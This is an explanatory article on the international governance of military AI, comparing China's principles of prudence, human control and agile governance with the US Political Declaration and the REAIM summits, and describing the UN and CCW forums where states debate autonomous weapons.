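# Principles for governing military AI: prudence, human control, agile governance and arms-race prevention

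## Military AI and the forums where states discuss it

Military AI is artificial intelligence that armed forces use for any purpose, from ordering spare parts to selecting targets. Since 2014 governments have debated weapons that attack without a further human decision, and since about 2023 they have debated military AI as a whole. China has called for prudence, human control and the prevention of an arms race, beginning with a position paper in 2021. The United States and the hosts of a series of international summits prefer the term "responsible" use. As of December 2026 no treaty deals specifically with military AI, so the weight of any principle depends on the kind of text that contains it and on which states had the power to block that text.

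### Weapons that select targets and software that recommends them

States have no agreed definition of AI. In *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, loosely describes AI as systems that learn, predict, decide and perform tasks at a level comparable to human intelligence. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, use the term as a catch-all for techniques that let machines solve problems that once only human thought could solve. Both descriptions are broad. In views gathered for a June 2025 report by the UN Secretary-General, governments listed intelligence and surveillance, command and control, cyber defence, logistics, training, threat detection and peacekeeping among the useful applications. Many of them saw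 the gravest risks in a smaller group of uses, those that support decisions to use force.

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. For example, an armed drone could fly to an area, search it, and attack a vehicle that matches its target profile without anyone confirming the choice. Activists say that drones able to strike independently have already been used in a few conflicts, though not widely, according to Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

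States disagree about the edges of the definition, and partly about whose weapons a future rule would cover. India, Japan and Singapore want the definition to cover only weapons that also *identify* targets, because they fear that looser wording would include guided missiles. New Zealand, Panama and the United Kingdom reply that selecting a target already includes identifying it. China, Israel, Russia and the United States insist on the word "lethal" (hence the abbreviation LAWS, for lethal autonomous weapons systems). Bruun and colleagues report that most other states would drop the word, since it might exempt a weapon that wounds people or destroys property.

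A decision-support system is software that analyses data and recommends targets or actions to a human, who formally decides. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, gives a current example, the Maven Smart System, which US forces used to help identify targets in Iran during the air campaign of February to April 2026. The labels are not quite settled, as Klare lists Maven under "automatic targeting systems" and reserves "decision support" for software that proposes courses of action to commanders. Maven still counts as decision support as defined here, because it helps people find targets but does not fire at them.

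The line matters because a rule that "a human must decide" would forbid the drone but allow Maven. Whether the human has enough time and information to decide well is a separate problem, which the oldest of the diplomatic talks do not address because they deal only with autonomous weapons. *Human rights in the shadow of military exceptionalism* (Joris, Siatitsa and Falchetta, 2026) describes those weapons as a narrow subset of what armed forces do with AI.

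### The rules of war, and two terms from strategy

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, already applies to all of these systems. Three of its rules recur in nearly every text on military AI:

- Distinction: an attacker may aim only at fighters and military objects, never at civilians or civilian property.
- Proportionality: even against a lawful target, an attack is illegal if the attacker expects civilian harm that is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage.
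- Precaution: those who plan and carry out attacks must take all feasible steps to spare civilians, such as checking the target, choosing a different weapon or giving a warning.

Proportionality requires weighing things that have no common unit, which is a large part of why lawyers doubt that a machine could apply it. Hardly any state denies that the rules cover AI, but states disagree about whether the rules are sufficient. Russia holds that existing law already governs autonomous weapons, while most governments at a November 2026 conference in Geneva maintained that the law's drafters did not have automated targeting in mind, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

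Two further terms, "arms race" and "strategic stability", come from strategy and have no legal definition. In an arms race, rivals arm in response to one another, each for fear of falling behind. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots quotes a 2025 UN draft resolution that lists "the risk of an emerging arms race" among the dangers of autonomous weapons. Strategic stability exists when no nuclear power has reason to strike first or to build up its forces out of fear.

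### What each kind of text obliges a state to do

Principles on military AI appear in documents of very different legal force, so readers can easily mistake a widely quoted phrase for an agreed rule.

A national position paper sets out one government's views. It does not bind other states, and the government can revise it at will. Diplomats read such papers mainly as a guide to what that government might accept later.

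A political declaration is a shared text that several states endorse. A state that ignores it may damage its reputation but breaks no law. The United States launched a declaration on responsible military use of AI in 2023, and many like-minded states adopted it. Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* reports that the United States has since suspended its efforts on the declaration, which suggests how weak such a commitment can be.

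General Assembly resolutions are recommendations that UN member states are free to ignore. The Assembly can, however, give instructions to the UN itself, and this has been its most tangible power on military AI so far. One resolution led to the Secretary-General's report, and another to a three-day meeting in Geneva. Lawyers also cite repeated, near-unanimous resolutions as evidence of customary law, the unwritten rules that bind states generally, but this argument is weaker when the states with the most advanced weapons keep voting no.

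A treaty legally binds only the states that join it. Like-minded governments negotiated the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines and the 2008 ban on cluster munitions outside the UN, and the United States, Russia and China have joined neither. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons face the same choice between a strict text without the major military powers and a weaker one that might include them.

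### The forums and their voting rules

| Forum | Who takes part in decisions | Decision rule | Force of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) and its expert group, Geneva | 128 parties | Consensus | A new protocol binds the states that accept it; reports and principles bind nobody |
| General Assembly and its First Committee, New York | All 193 UN members | Majority vote | Recommendation |
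| Security Council, New York | 15 members | Nine votes, and no veto from China, France, Russia, the UK or the US | Can bind every UN member |
| UN Disarmament Commission, New York | All UN members | Consensus | Recommendation |
| REAIM summits (Responsible AI in the Military Domain) | States that the hosts invite | Each state signs or declines | Political commitment |

The CCW is a framework treaty made up of a general convention and five protocols, each on a type of weapon, and its parties can add more. The 1995 protocol banned blinding laser weapons before any army had used them, a precedent that Reaching Critical Will's *Group of governmental experts meets to discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva* (2017) cited when the present talks began. A state that joins the CCW must accept at least two protocols but can decline the others, so a new protocol on autonomous weapons would not automatically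 bind all 128 parties.

This flexible structure suited the subject, but Carnegie Council's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* points to another attraction for the governments that chose the CCW. The CCW works by consensus, so a single state can block any mandate or decision. The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which has met on autonomous weapons since 2017, follows the same rule. Its 2018 mandate, as recorded by the United Nations, required it to "conduct its work and adopt its report by consensus". Any state can therefore block a text at two stages, first among the experts and then among the parties.

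The CCW's review conference of November 2026 illustrates how this affects wording. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) follows one proposal through the week. It began as a mandate to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, backed by a clear majority. By Thursday evening its operative parts were in square brackets, which mark disputed language, and "consider and formulate" had been proposed as a replacement for "negotiate". At about two o'clock on Saturday morning the text still provided for negotiating an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the reference to prohibitions was gone. Løvold writes for a newsletter of Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, and some of the account relies on what delegates said about closed-door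 talks. The outcome is not in doubt, however, as JURIST also reports a two-year mandate to elaborate an instrument, with its legal status left open.

Bruun and colleagues found that in 2025 most states that want binding rules still regarded the CCW as the best place for the subject. This is understandable, because the major military powers take part in it. Those powers do so because the veto lets them block any outcome they dislike.

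The First Committee in New York, where all UN members deal with disarmament, meets each October and sends its drafts to the full General Assembly for a final vote. Members rarely all agree there either, and 49 of the 63 texts the committee adopted in 2025 went to a recorded vote, according to a UN summary of the session. But a few opponents cannot block a text. In December 2025 the Assembly adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 6, with Russia and the United States among the six. That majority was large enough under either rule in the UN Charter, which requires a simple majority on most matters and two-thirds on "important questions", including recommendations on peace and security.

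The timing of the two forums' decisions makes it hard to use one as leverage against the other. As Just Security observed in mid-2026, the First Committee votes in October and the CCW decides in November. Supporters of a new process in New York had to either launch it before they knew the outcome in Geneva or wait a year.

The Security Council is the only UN body in the table that could impose rules on every member state, but it has not tried to. It held formal meetings on AI in 2023, 2024 and September 2025. South Korea convened the most recent one for an exchange of views and did not seek a decision. Any of the five permanent members could veto a binding text, and at least two, Russia and the United States, oppose binding rules in the other forums.

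The Disarmament Commission has a smaller role. Russia proposed it in June 2026 as the forum for talks on military AI, but the United States had opposed an agenda item there on emerging technologies earlier that year, and the commission could meet only informally.

The REAIM summits, which the Netherlands and South Korea launched in 2023, avoid vetoes by letting each government decide whether to sign. They also include companies, which supply much of the technology. Their drawback is limited legitimacy. The hosts did not invite Russia, and the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS) records the criticism that the summits lack the inclusiveness and formal standing of universal bodies. Attendance also does not imply support, since only 35 of the 80 states at the 2026 summit in A Coruña signed its recommendations, as Ermert (2026) reported in *Artificial Intelligence*.

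### From autonomous weapons to all military AI

For most of a decade the diplomacy dealt with weapons alone. The entries up to 2021 follow UNODA's *Timeline of LAWS in the CCW*.

- 2013–2014: Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, reports on lethal robots. The CCW parties respond by holding a first informal meeting of experts.
- 2016–2017: The parties set up the GGE, which meets for the first time the following year.
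- 2019: They adopt eleven guiding principles on autonomous weapons, none of them legally binding.
- 2021: They affirm that humanitarian law applies in full to such weapons. China publishes its position paper on the military use of AI.
- 2023: The subject widens. The first REAIM summit meets in The Hague, the United States launches its declaration, and the Security Council holds its first meeting on AI. The General Assembly adopts its first resolution on autonomous weapons.
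- 2024: In December the Assembly adopts its first resolution on military AI as a whole.
- 2025: The Secretary-General reports on military AI, and the Assembly calls a meeting to discuss the report.
- 2026: That meeting takes place in Geneva in June, the first on military AI under UN auspices. In the autumn the Korean-Dutch resolution on the subject passes for a third year running, according to Korea.net's *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year*.

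The debate on military AI in general is much less mature than the one on autonomous weapons. When the UN Secretary-General asked for views on autonomous weapons in 2024, 73 states answered. A year later, only 31 answered on military AI in general. Bruun and colleagues infer that governments have better-developed positions on autonomous weapons, or more capacity to discuss them. The June 2026 meeting fits that reading. Participants were still debating what "AI in the military domain" means, and the United States stayed away. Most states there wanted a permanent UN process, and many favoured a working group open to every member, but they had not agreed on its mandate or on whether it should decide by vote or by consensus.

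### The separate track for civilian AI

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Their founding resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (UN General Assembly, 2025), limits the work of both to "the non-military domain", so the panel may assess a commercial language model but not its use in a targeting system. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, does some of the research on military AI and opened a centre on AI, peace and security in June 2026.

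Joris and colleagues, who work for the rights groups ARTICLE 19 and Privacy International, think the separation is hard to defend. The same companies sell general-purpose models and cloud services to civilian and military customers, and states have already accepted principles of transparency, accountability and oversight for civilian AI on which military rules could build. They are surely right about the technology, but their argument has a weaker legal basis than they imply. They cite a 2024 resolution in which the Assembly called on states not to use AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law, but that resolution, too, covers only non-military systems. The EU's AI Act exempts systems that serve exclusively military purposes, and the Council of Europe's convention on AI leaves out national defence.

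Agreement on civilian AI is also weakening. The Assembly set up the panel and the dialogue without a vote, but on 25 November 2026 one of its committees approved a further draft on non-military AI by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions (EconoTimes, *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote*, 2026). The European Union and the United States were among those that objected.

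## China's principles from 2021 to 2026

China set out its position on military AI in December 2021, in a short paper for the CCW's Sixth Review Conference in Geneva. The paper covered every military use of AI, although the CCW talks dealt only with autonomous weapons. Chinese officials have returned to the subject in at least nine documents and speeches since then, with little change in the core vocabulary but more in the practical demands. In 2021 China asked that people be able to suspend a weapon at any time and that states restrict the military use of AI data. Neither request appears in the later documents or in the published accounts of the later speeches.

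### The eight headings of 2021

The *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, has eight headings, and under each of them China asks something of other states:

- Strategic security: all countries, "especially major countries", should develop and use military AI in a prudent and responsible manner and refrain from seeking "absolute military advantage". China's stated worry is that they will otherwise misjudge one another, escalate conflicts and upset the strategic balance.
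- Military policy: countries may build advanced weapons for legitimate defence, but they should never use military AI to start a war or pursue hegemony. Nor should they use a lead in AI to undermine another country's sovereignty or territory.
- Law and ethics: countries should put people's well-being first, make sure that new weapons comply with international humanitarian law, and try to reduce civilian casualties and damage.
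- Technological security: AI should become more secure, reliable and manageable. Weapons must be under human control, with efforts to ensure "human suspension at any time". Countries should keep AI data secure and restrict its military use.
- Research and development: countries should show more self-restraint in research, build human-machine interaction into a weapon's whole life cycle, hold humans finally responsible, set up a mechanism for accountability and train operators.
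- Risk management: countries should regulate military AI by tier and category, avoid the premature use of technologies that could have serious consequences, and limit proliferation.
- Rule-making: governments should talk to one another and to companies and researchers, and work towards a universal regime that rests on broad consensus.
- Cooperation: developed countries should help developing ones to govern AI. All should stop "overstretching the notion of national security" and remove man-made barriers in science and technology.

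Some of these requests are much easier to verify than others. An inspector can test a stop function, at least while the radio link holds, but nobody can test for "absolute military advantage" because China gives no measure of it. The request about data is the least clear because China did not define AI data, which could mean civilian records that companies give to an army or everything an army uses to train its models. Major military powers are unlikely to accept the second meaning, because it would limit their freedom to train target-recognition software on their own drone footage.

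The paper is also not a draft treaty. It mostly uses "need to" and "should", and even the line on suspension is worded as a call for efforts rather than a result. But it contains more operational detail than anything China has published on military AI since.

### From one sentence to five principles

China's next text, the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), was about AI in general. President Xi Jinping announced it at the third Belt and Road Forum in October 2023, and China then had it circulated at the UN through a *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023). In the version published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, only one sentence concerns armed forces. It repeats the call for a prudent and responsible attitude, again singles out major countries, and omits the earlier phrase about absolute advantage. The Initiative also contains two terms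 that China later used in its military texts, a "people-centered approach" and "agile governance". "Agile governance" appears alongside a proposal to test AI systems by level of risk and manage them in tiers.

At the REAIM summit in Seoul in September 2024, the Chinese delegation presented five principles: prudence and responsibility, AI for good, a people-centred approach, agile governance, and multilateralism. A foreign ministry spokesperson repeated them in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on September 11, 2024* (2024). The head of the delegation, Ma Shengkun, urged states to respect one another's security concerns, avoid miscalculation and prevent an arms race, according to Global Times' *Chinese delegation elaborates on China's principles of AI governance at summit* (2024). Ma also asked for risk assessment, staff training and graded management.

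China set out the five principles most fully in April 2025, in its reply to the UN Secretary-General's request for views on military AI. The reply, *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025), defines prudence as not seeking absolute military advantage through AI and not undermining other countries' legitimate security interests. The people-centred approach covers human responsibility, human control of weapons, dignity and human rights. AI for good means military applications should help maintain peace, comply with humanitarian law and reduce collateral casualties. Agile governance means assessing risks in advance, training people and limiting proliferation without hindering innovation. Multilateralism means supporting the UN in "fulfilling its due role" and basing rules on broad participation and consensus.

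China also made three proposals for the next phase. States should agree on clear guidelines so that AI does not become a tool of invasion or hegemony. They should improve governance through tests graded by risk, national laws, ethical guidelines and training. They should also cooperate more by coordinating policy and helping one another build capacity. China took the sentence on testing, agile governance and tiered management almost word for word from its 2023 Initiative, which covered all AI, and applied it to armed forces.

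The 2025 submission adds a reference to human rights that the 2021 paper lacks. It leaves out suspension, data limits, self-restraint in research and the warning against premature use, all of which appear in the 2021 paper. One prohibition also looks narrower in English, since the 2021 paper rules out using military AI to start a war and the 2025 submission rules out using it for "launching an invasion". This difference may be an accident of drafting, because the Chinese word in the 2025 text, 侵略, covers aggression generally.

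In November 2025, China addressed military AI in a much more authoritative document, *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*, a white paper from its State Council Information Office. China had issued white papers on arms control in 1995 and 2005. The Jamestown Foundation's *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda* calls the new edition "a qualitative leap" because it has a full chapter on governing outer space, cyberspace and AI.

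The part on military AI is only a few paragraphs long. It keeps the people-centred approach, AI for good, human responsibility and human control, and adds that people and not weapons should decide the outcome of a war, an old theme in Chinese military thought. It mentions a quality control system and a mechanism for responding to risks, but not "agile governance" or tiered regulation. Unlike the 2021 paper, it also makes a promise about China's own conduct, that China "does not and will not engage in any AI arms race". But in the same sentence the government says it is advancing its military use of AI in line with global trends and its own security needs. *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, by the Washington research centre CSET, recounts that as early as 2017 Xi called on the armed forces to speed up that work.

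China repeated the five principles at the A Coruña summit in February 2026. According to the official readout, which Geopolitechs translated in *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, the delegation's leader, Li Chijiang, called on states to "abandon the obsession with absolute military advantage" and to keep weapons always under human control. Li also repeated the promise not to join an AI arms race and made a new one, to "maintain policy transparency". In the nuclear chapter of the white paper, the government argues that transparency about intentions and policies is currently the most useful kind. If it takes the same view of AI, China could keep the transparency promise by publishing position papers, without disclosing any AI systems.

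The speeches of 2026 are shorter and vary more. In June, China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, addressed the UN meeting on military AI in Geneva. Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026) summarises the speech as four calls: for peace and justice, for prudence, for respect for humanitarian principles, and for talks among many states. Shen also called the military use of AI an irreversible trend and asked that weapons remain under human control "at all times".

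On 23 September China's permanent representative, Fu Cong, spoke at another Security Council meeting on AI. Fu opposed using AI weapons for indiscriminate attacks or deliberate attacks on civilians, and wanted humans always to make the final decision, as Xinhua reported in *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026). Two weeks later Sun Xiaobo, head of the foreign ministry's arms control department, proposed four principles to the First Committee. China Daily's *China urges stronger arms control cooperation* (2026) lists them as human control, responsible use, differentiated regulation and inclusive consultation.

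### The wording side by side

| Text | Absolute military advantage | Arms race | People-centred approach | Human control of weapons | Suspension at any time; limits on military data | Agile governance and graded rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position paper, December 2021 | Refrain from seeking it | Prevent | Well-being "front and center" | Yes | Both | Graded rules only |
| Global Initiative, October 2023 | No | No | Yes, for all AI | Yes, for all AI | Neither | Both, for all AI |
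| Seoul speech, September 2024 | Not reported | Prevent | Yes | Not reported | Not reported | Both |
| UN submission, April 2025 | Refrain from seeking it | Prevent | Yes | Yes | Neither | Both |
| White paper (AI section), November 2025 | No | Prevent; China will not join one | Yes | Yes | Neither | Neither |
| A Coruña speech, February 2026 | Abandon the "obsession" | China will not join one | Yes | Yes, "always" | Not reported | Both |
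| Geneva speech, June 2026 | Not reported | Not reported | "Humanitarian principles" | Yes, "at all times" | Not reported | Not reported |
| First Committee speech, October 2026 | Do not seek it | Avoid | "Human-led" | Yes | Not reported | Graded rules only |

"Not reported" is weaker evidence than "no" because summaries leave things out. For example, China Daily's account of the October 2026 speech lists differentiated regulation among the four principles but omits a passage against "small circle" governance alliances. The Chinese-language account carried by the Ningbo news site 中国宁波网, *中国代表：日本已成为威胁地区和平稳定的突出因素* (2026), includes that passage but does not mention differentiated regulation. The three full texts after 2021 are therefore the best guide to what China has dropped.

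They confirm that the 2021 demand for suspension has been dropped. The nearest later phrases about weapons are "always" and "at all times", both from 2026, although the 2023 Initiative already included a call for AI in general to always remain under human control. These phrases do not clearly require that people be able to stop a weapon after launch, although a weapon that nobody can stop is hardly under control at all times. A government could argue that it controls a weapon by fixing the target type, the area and the time limit before launch, and the 2021 wording would have made that argument harder. Fu's phrase about the final power of decision does not clearly require it either, because a person can take the last decision and then be unable to call the weapon back. The idea remains in China's position in the CCW talks, where its separate definition of "unacceptable" autonomous weapons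 includes the impossibility of stopping them.

Less of the data limit survives in the later documents. The 2023 Initiative deals with data only in terms of privacy, security and quality, and the 2025 submission does not deal with data at all. None of the later documents explains either omission. Brevity may be the reason, since the five principles are much shorter than the eight headings. But the 2025 submission included three further proposals, so it had room for a clause on suspension.

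"Agile governance" became more prominent over the period, though less steadily than the official lists suggest. The 2021 paper doesn't use the term but already includes graded regulation, which is most of its substance. The 2023 Initiative uses the term for AI in general. China applied it to armed forces in 2024, left it out of the white paper, and used it again at A Coruña. The term mainly added a proviso against hindering new technology, which appears in the 2025 principle. The 2021 heading on risk management had instead warned against using immature technology too early.

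### What "people-centred" means

The Chinese phrase is 以人为本, roughly "taking people as the basis". It appears in the original text of China's 2025 submission, *中国根据联大第79/239(2024)号决议就人工智能军事应用机遇和挑战问题提交的文件*. Official translators write "people-centered", others "human-centered", and the English version of the A Coruña readout contains both. A switch between the two terms comes from the translator and doesn't indicate a change in policy.

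In the 2025 submission, the people-centred principle has three parts: humans always bear final responsibility, people control the relevant weapon systems, and military applications respect human dignity, human rights and what China calls the common values of humanity. Human control is therefore only one part of a people-centred approach.

Human control concerns a particular weapon and the people who operate it. It depends on whether someone chose the target, whether that person could narrow the mission, and whether anybody could stop it. The people-centred approach concerns what an armed force uses AI for and who answers for the result, so it also applies to software that does not control weapons. Suppose an army uses a surveillance system to sort the inhabitants of an occupied town by ethnic group. If an officer supervises the system closely and can switch it off in a second, it is under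 human control, but it is not people-centred on any ordinary understanding of dignity and human rights. Conversely, a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles faster than the crew could approve each shot protects people, which fits the concern for well-being, but the crew has little control at the moment of firing.

The wider principle is harder to apply because China has not specified which human is responsible. The Chinese text assigns responsibility to 人类, "humankind", which does not identify anyone a court could try. The term could refer to a commander, an operator, a programmer or a government. In 2021 China did ask states to set up an accountability mechanism for military AI. The 2023 Initiative contains a similar request for AI in general, but the 2025 submission does not.

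A third expression, "human primacy", became prominent in March 2026, when a defence ministry spokesperson, Jiang Bin, answered a question about American forces' use of AI against Venezuela and Iran. Jiang warned against letting AI influence war decisions excessively and against "giving algorithms the power to determine life and death", as Xinhua reported in *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026). In the bilingual transcript in Tencent News' *人工智能军事应用应坚持由人主导、防止失控*, the Chinese for "human primacy" is 由人主导 ("led by people"). Sun used the same four characters in October, but China Daily's English version has "human control".

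Most of the Chinese texts apply human control to "relevant weapon systems", a phrase that leaves out decision-support software such as Maven. Jiang's objection to AI having too much influence on war decisions would cover such software. But Jiang was speaking as a spokesperson about another country's armed forces, and China has not so far made this a rule for its own.

Other countries also use the language of people-centred AI. At the Seoul summit, some 60 countries, but not China, endorsed a document that called for military AI to be "ethical and human-centric", according to DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use* (2024).

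### Two readings of China's motives

Chinese officials present these principles as a governance programme for everyone, but sceptics see them as diplomacy aimed at holding back the United States while China catches up. The texts contain some support for both views.

One reason to think China is sincere is that it has called for prudence and human control for five years, in Geneva, New York, Seoul and A Coruña. It also put human control into a government white paper, which would be more embarrassing to retreat from than a speech. The principles also resemble China's domestic AI policy. LeidenAsiaCentre (2025), a Dutch research centre, describes the logic of that policy as "prudent but accommodative" and advises European governments to understand China's international behaviour in that light. Agile governance can also be described as a mixture of caution and room for innovation.

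China has also taken part in the talks and spoke at the June 2026 meeting in Geneva, which the United States did not attend. A delegation from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) also took part and stayed on for unofficial dialogues with foreign experts, according to *CISS Participates in International AI Conferences and Academic Exchanges in Geneva* (2026). In China, CISS held a seminar on the risks, law and governance of military AI, where the director of UNIDIR spoke. *CISS Hosts Seminar on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2026) lists participants from the Academy of Military Sciences, which belongs to the armed forces. Their attendance has some significance because diplomats do not command the army, but it is evidence only of interest in the subject, not of restraint.

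The sceptics' best evidence is the language about advantage, because China has made clear that it is aimed at the United States. The white paper accuses "a certain country" of seeking absolute strategic superiority, and its details, which include the Golden Dome missile defence system, clearly refer to the United States. In October 2026 Sun named the country, telling the First Committee that the United States was "obsessed with absolute strategic advantages", according to Xinhua's *Chinese envoy blasts U.S. obsession with absolute strategic advantages at UNGA* (2026). That complaint was about nuclear forces, missile defence and alliances. But in the same speech Sun asked states not to seek absolute military superiority through AI, and Li had used the word "obsession" about military AI eight months earlier.

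The attention to trade is a second piece of evidence. The 2021 paper, the 2023 Initiative and the white paper all object to technological barriers, and the white paper attacks the "small yard with high fences" approach, a phrase the US government has used to defend its export controls. If other states accepted the whole package, China would gain better access to advanced technology in return for principles that nobody can measure.

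Third, the principles barely restrict China's own programme. States may strengthen their "legitimate defense capabilities", and each judges for itself what is legitimate. Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło (2026), in *Framing AI at the UN*, a study of China's statements in 2024 and 2025, conclude that the vagueness is deliberate and call it "normative ambiguity". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) similarly argues that, on AI in general, China endorses broad principles of responsible development but resists enforceable limits on its own progress. Critics voiced similar suspicions before most of the texts appeared. In an article on two earlier Chinese papers about autonomous weapons, Lawfare found "strategic ambiguity" and a wish to keep options open. It compared the papers with China's diplomacy on cyberspace, where China denounced American "hegemonism" for years while developing offensive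 capabilities of its own. Asia Times saw the 2021 paper as an attempt to appear responsible and remarked on its "standard jargon".

China refused to endorse either the Seoul document or the A Coruña one. Geopolitechs summarises an unusually frank explanation by Jin Liang, a reporter at the official newspaper Beijing Daily. Jin wrote that China is catching up quickly in military AI and needs to preserve room for independent development and deployment. Jin also cited China's doubts about vague terms such as "responsible use", although the first of China's own principles is to be prudent and responsible. Jin's explanation is a journalist's analysis and not an official statement, but it is close to what the sceptics suspect.

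The refusals are weaker evidence of insincerity than they seem, however. The United States did not sign at A Coruña either, and a sincere supporter of arms control might share Jin's other objections, that nobody could verify compliance and that the declaration would do little to help latecomers. China can also oppose American superiority and still be sincerely concerned, because a country that is behind has an honest interest in rules that restrain the leader, much as a smaller firm may truly believe in competition law. LeidenAsiaCentre similarly finds in China's AI diplomacy both an ambition to shape the rules in its own favour and a fear of isolation.

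A better test is whether China would accept a rule that constrains it. Its requests on advantage, arms races and trade do not test this, because they either restrict mainly the United States or set no threshold that China could cross, so the sceptical reading seems stronger there. A rule that people must be able to direct and stop a weapon, however, would constrain Chinese engineers as much as American ones, and China has asked for human control in every full text. But the demand for suspension, which would have been the most restrictive part, has disappeared, and this counts against the sincere reading.

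The principles may also have more than one motive. LeidenAsiaCentre describes Chinese AI policymaking as highly contested, with many actors besides the national government. Diplomats wrote most of the texts and may well mean what they wrote, but none of the texts is an order to the Chinese armed forces, which would have to carry out the principles.

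## Responsible use in the American declaration and the REAIM summits

American officials wrote their principles as a list of good practice for defence ministries, while China addressed most of its principles to other governments, above all the United States. The United States launched its *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* on 16 February 2023, at the end of the first REAIM summit. In November it published the final text, without a nuclear clause that was in the first version. The three REAIM documents share the declaration's central idea of "responsible use", which is that armed forces may adopt AI widely provided they obey the law, test their systems and keep people answerable for them.

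### The ten measures of the Political Declaration

The declaration covers far more than weapons. As Steene and Jenks (2023), in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, explain, its term "military AI capabilities" includes payroll and recruitment software as well as intelligence systems and weapons. Steene, a Pentagon adviser, helped to develop the text. The endorsing states agreed that they should:

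1. make sure that their armed forces adopt and apply the principles;
2. take steps such as legal reviews to keep their use of AI lawful, and consider using AI to protect civilians better;
3. have senior officials oversee the development and deployment of "high-consequence" systems, including weapons;
4. take active steps to minimise unintended bias;
5. make sure that the relevant staff exercise appropriate care;
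6. use methods, data sources and documentation that their own defence personnel can inspect and audit;
7. train the people who use AI or approve its use, so that they know its limits and do not simply trust its output;
8. give each system explicit, well-defined uses and design it for them;
9. test systems rigorously throughout their lives, and monitor those that keep learning;
10. build in safeguards against failure, such as the ability to switch off a deployed system that behaves in unintended ways.

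Qualifying words limit some of these measures. The measure on bias covers only "unintended" bias, because an army might deliberately build promotion software that favours officers with language skills. The sixth measure gives audit access only to a state's own defence personnel, not to allies, courts or outside inspectors.

The tenth measure is the nearest American equivalent of "human suspension at any time", which China requested in 2021 and then dropped. It is weaker in one respect, because it concerns systems that behave in unintended ways. Suppose a drone is flying towards a target as its designers intended when civilians walk into the area. The tenth measure does not clearly require that the commander be able to call the drone back, because nothing has malfunctioned. The measure is broader in another respect, because it applies to all military AI, whereas China's request concerned weapons.

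The measures use the word "should", but a separate list of follow-up commitments uses "will". Endorsing states commit to implementing the measures, making their commitment public, releasing "appropriate information" about what they have done, continuing to meet, refining the measures or adding new ones, and promoting the measures to other governments. The declaration sets no deadline or reporting format and creates no body to review the results. Steene and Jenks stress that it adds no obligation under international law.

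Support for the declaration grew quickly at first, from 32 endorsing states on 1 November 2023 to 47 later that month, according to Vergun's *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries*. The list published by the U.S. State Department (2023) includes close allies such as the United Kingdom, Japan and South Korea, but also Libya, Liberia and Malawi. China and Russia did not endorse the declaration. By the first plenary meeting, in March 2024, 54 states had endorsed it. Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024) records that 161 participants from 60 countries attended, and that the endorsing states planned three working groups chaired by Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States.

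### The declaration under the present US administration

The working group process stopped when the US administration changed in 2025, according to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*, published in February 2026. Four of the five chairs came from other countries and could in principle have carried on, but they did not. This suggests that the process depended heavily on American staff and interest.

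The new administration has explained its general attitude to international AI governance, though not in a statement about the declaration itself. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, it complained that "too many" international efforts have promoted "burdensome" regulations or "cultural agendas that do not align with American values" (quoted in Grantland, Tiwari and colleagues, *AI Policies for Defense and Security*, 2026). When the United States voted against the UN resolution on military AI that October, its delegation objected to a regime of "centralized control over a critical technology".

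The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 conflicts more directly with the ten measures. Just Security found that it mentions responsible AI only in a subtitle and restricts AI only to "any lawful use". Ariga (2026), in *Racing Ahead, Falling Apart*, a commentary from the Japan Institute of International Affairs, quotes the strategy's slogan "speed wins" and a passage accepting that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The strategy also directs the forces to deploy the most advanced commercial models within 30 days of their public release, which leaves little time for the rigorous testing in the ninth measure. The eighth measure, which calls for "explicit, well-defined uses", is even harder to satisfy because a general-purpose language model has no such uses until the armed forces specify them.

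A lawful-use standard also leaves less room for voluntary limits than the declaration seems meant to allow. Ariga reports that in February 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous targeting and mass surveillance. The government responded with a ban, but American forces still used the company's Claude model during the strikes on Iran.

None of this cancels the declaration, and the other endorsing states can still apply it at home.

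### The Call to Action of 2023

The first REAIM summit, held in The Hague in 2023, ended with a 25-point Call to Action. According to the Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM 2023 Call to Action* (2023), about 2,000 delegates from governments, companies, universities and campaign groups attended. The organisers invited all of these groups to join the call.

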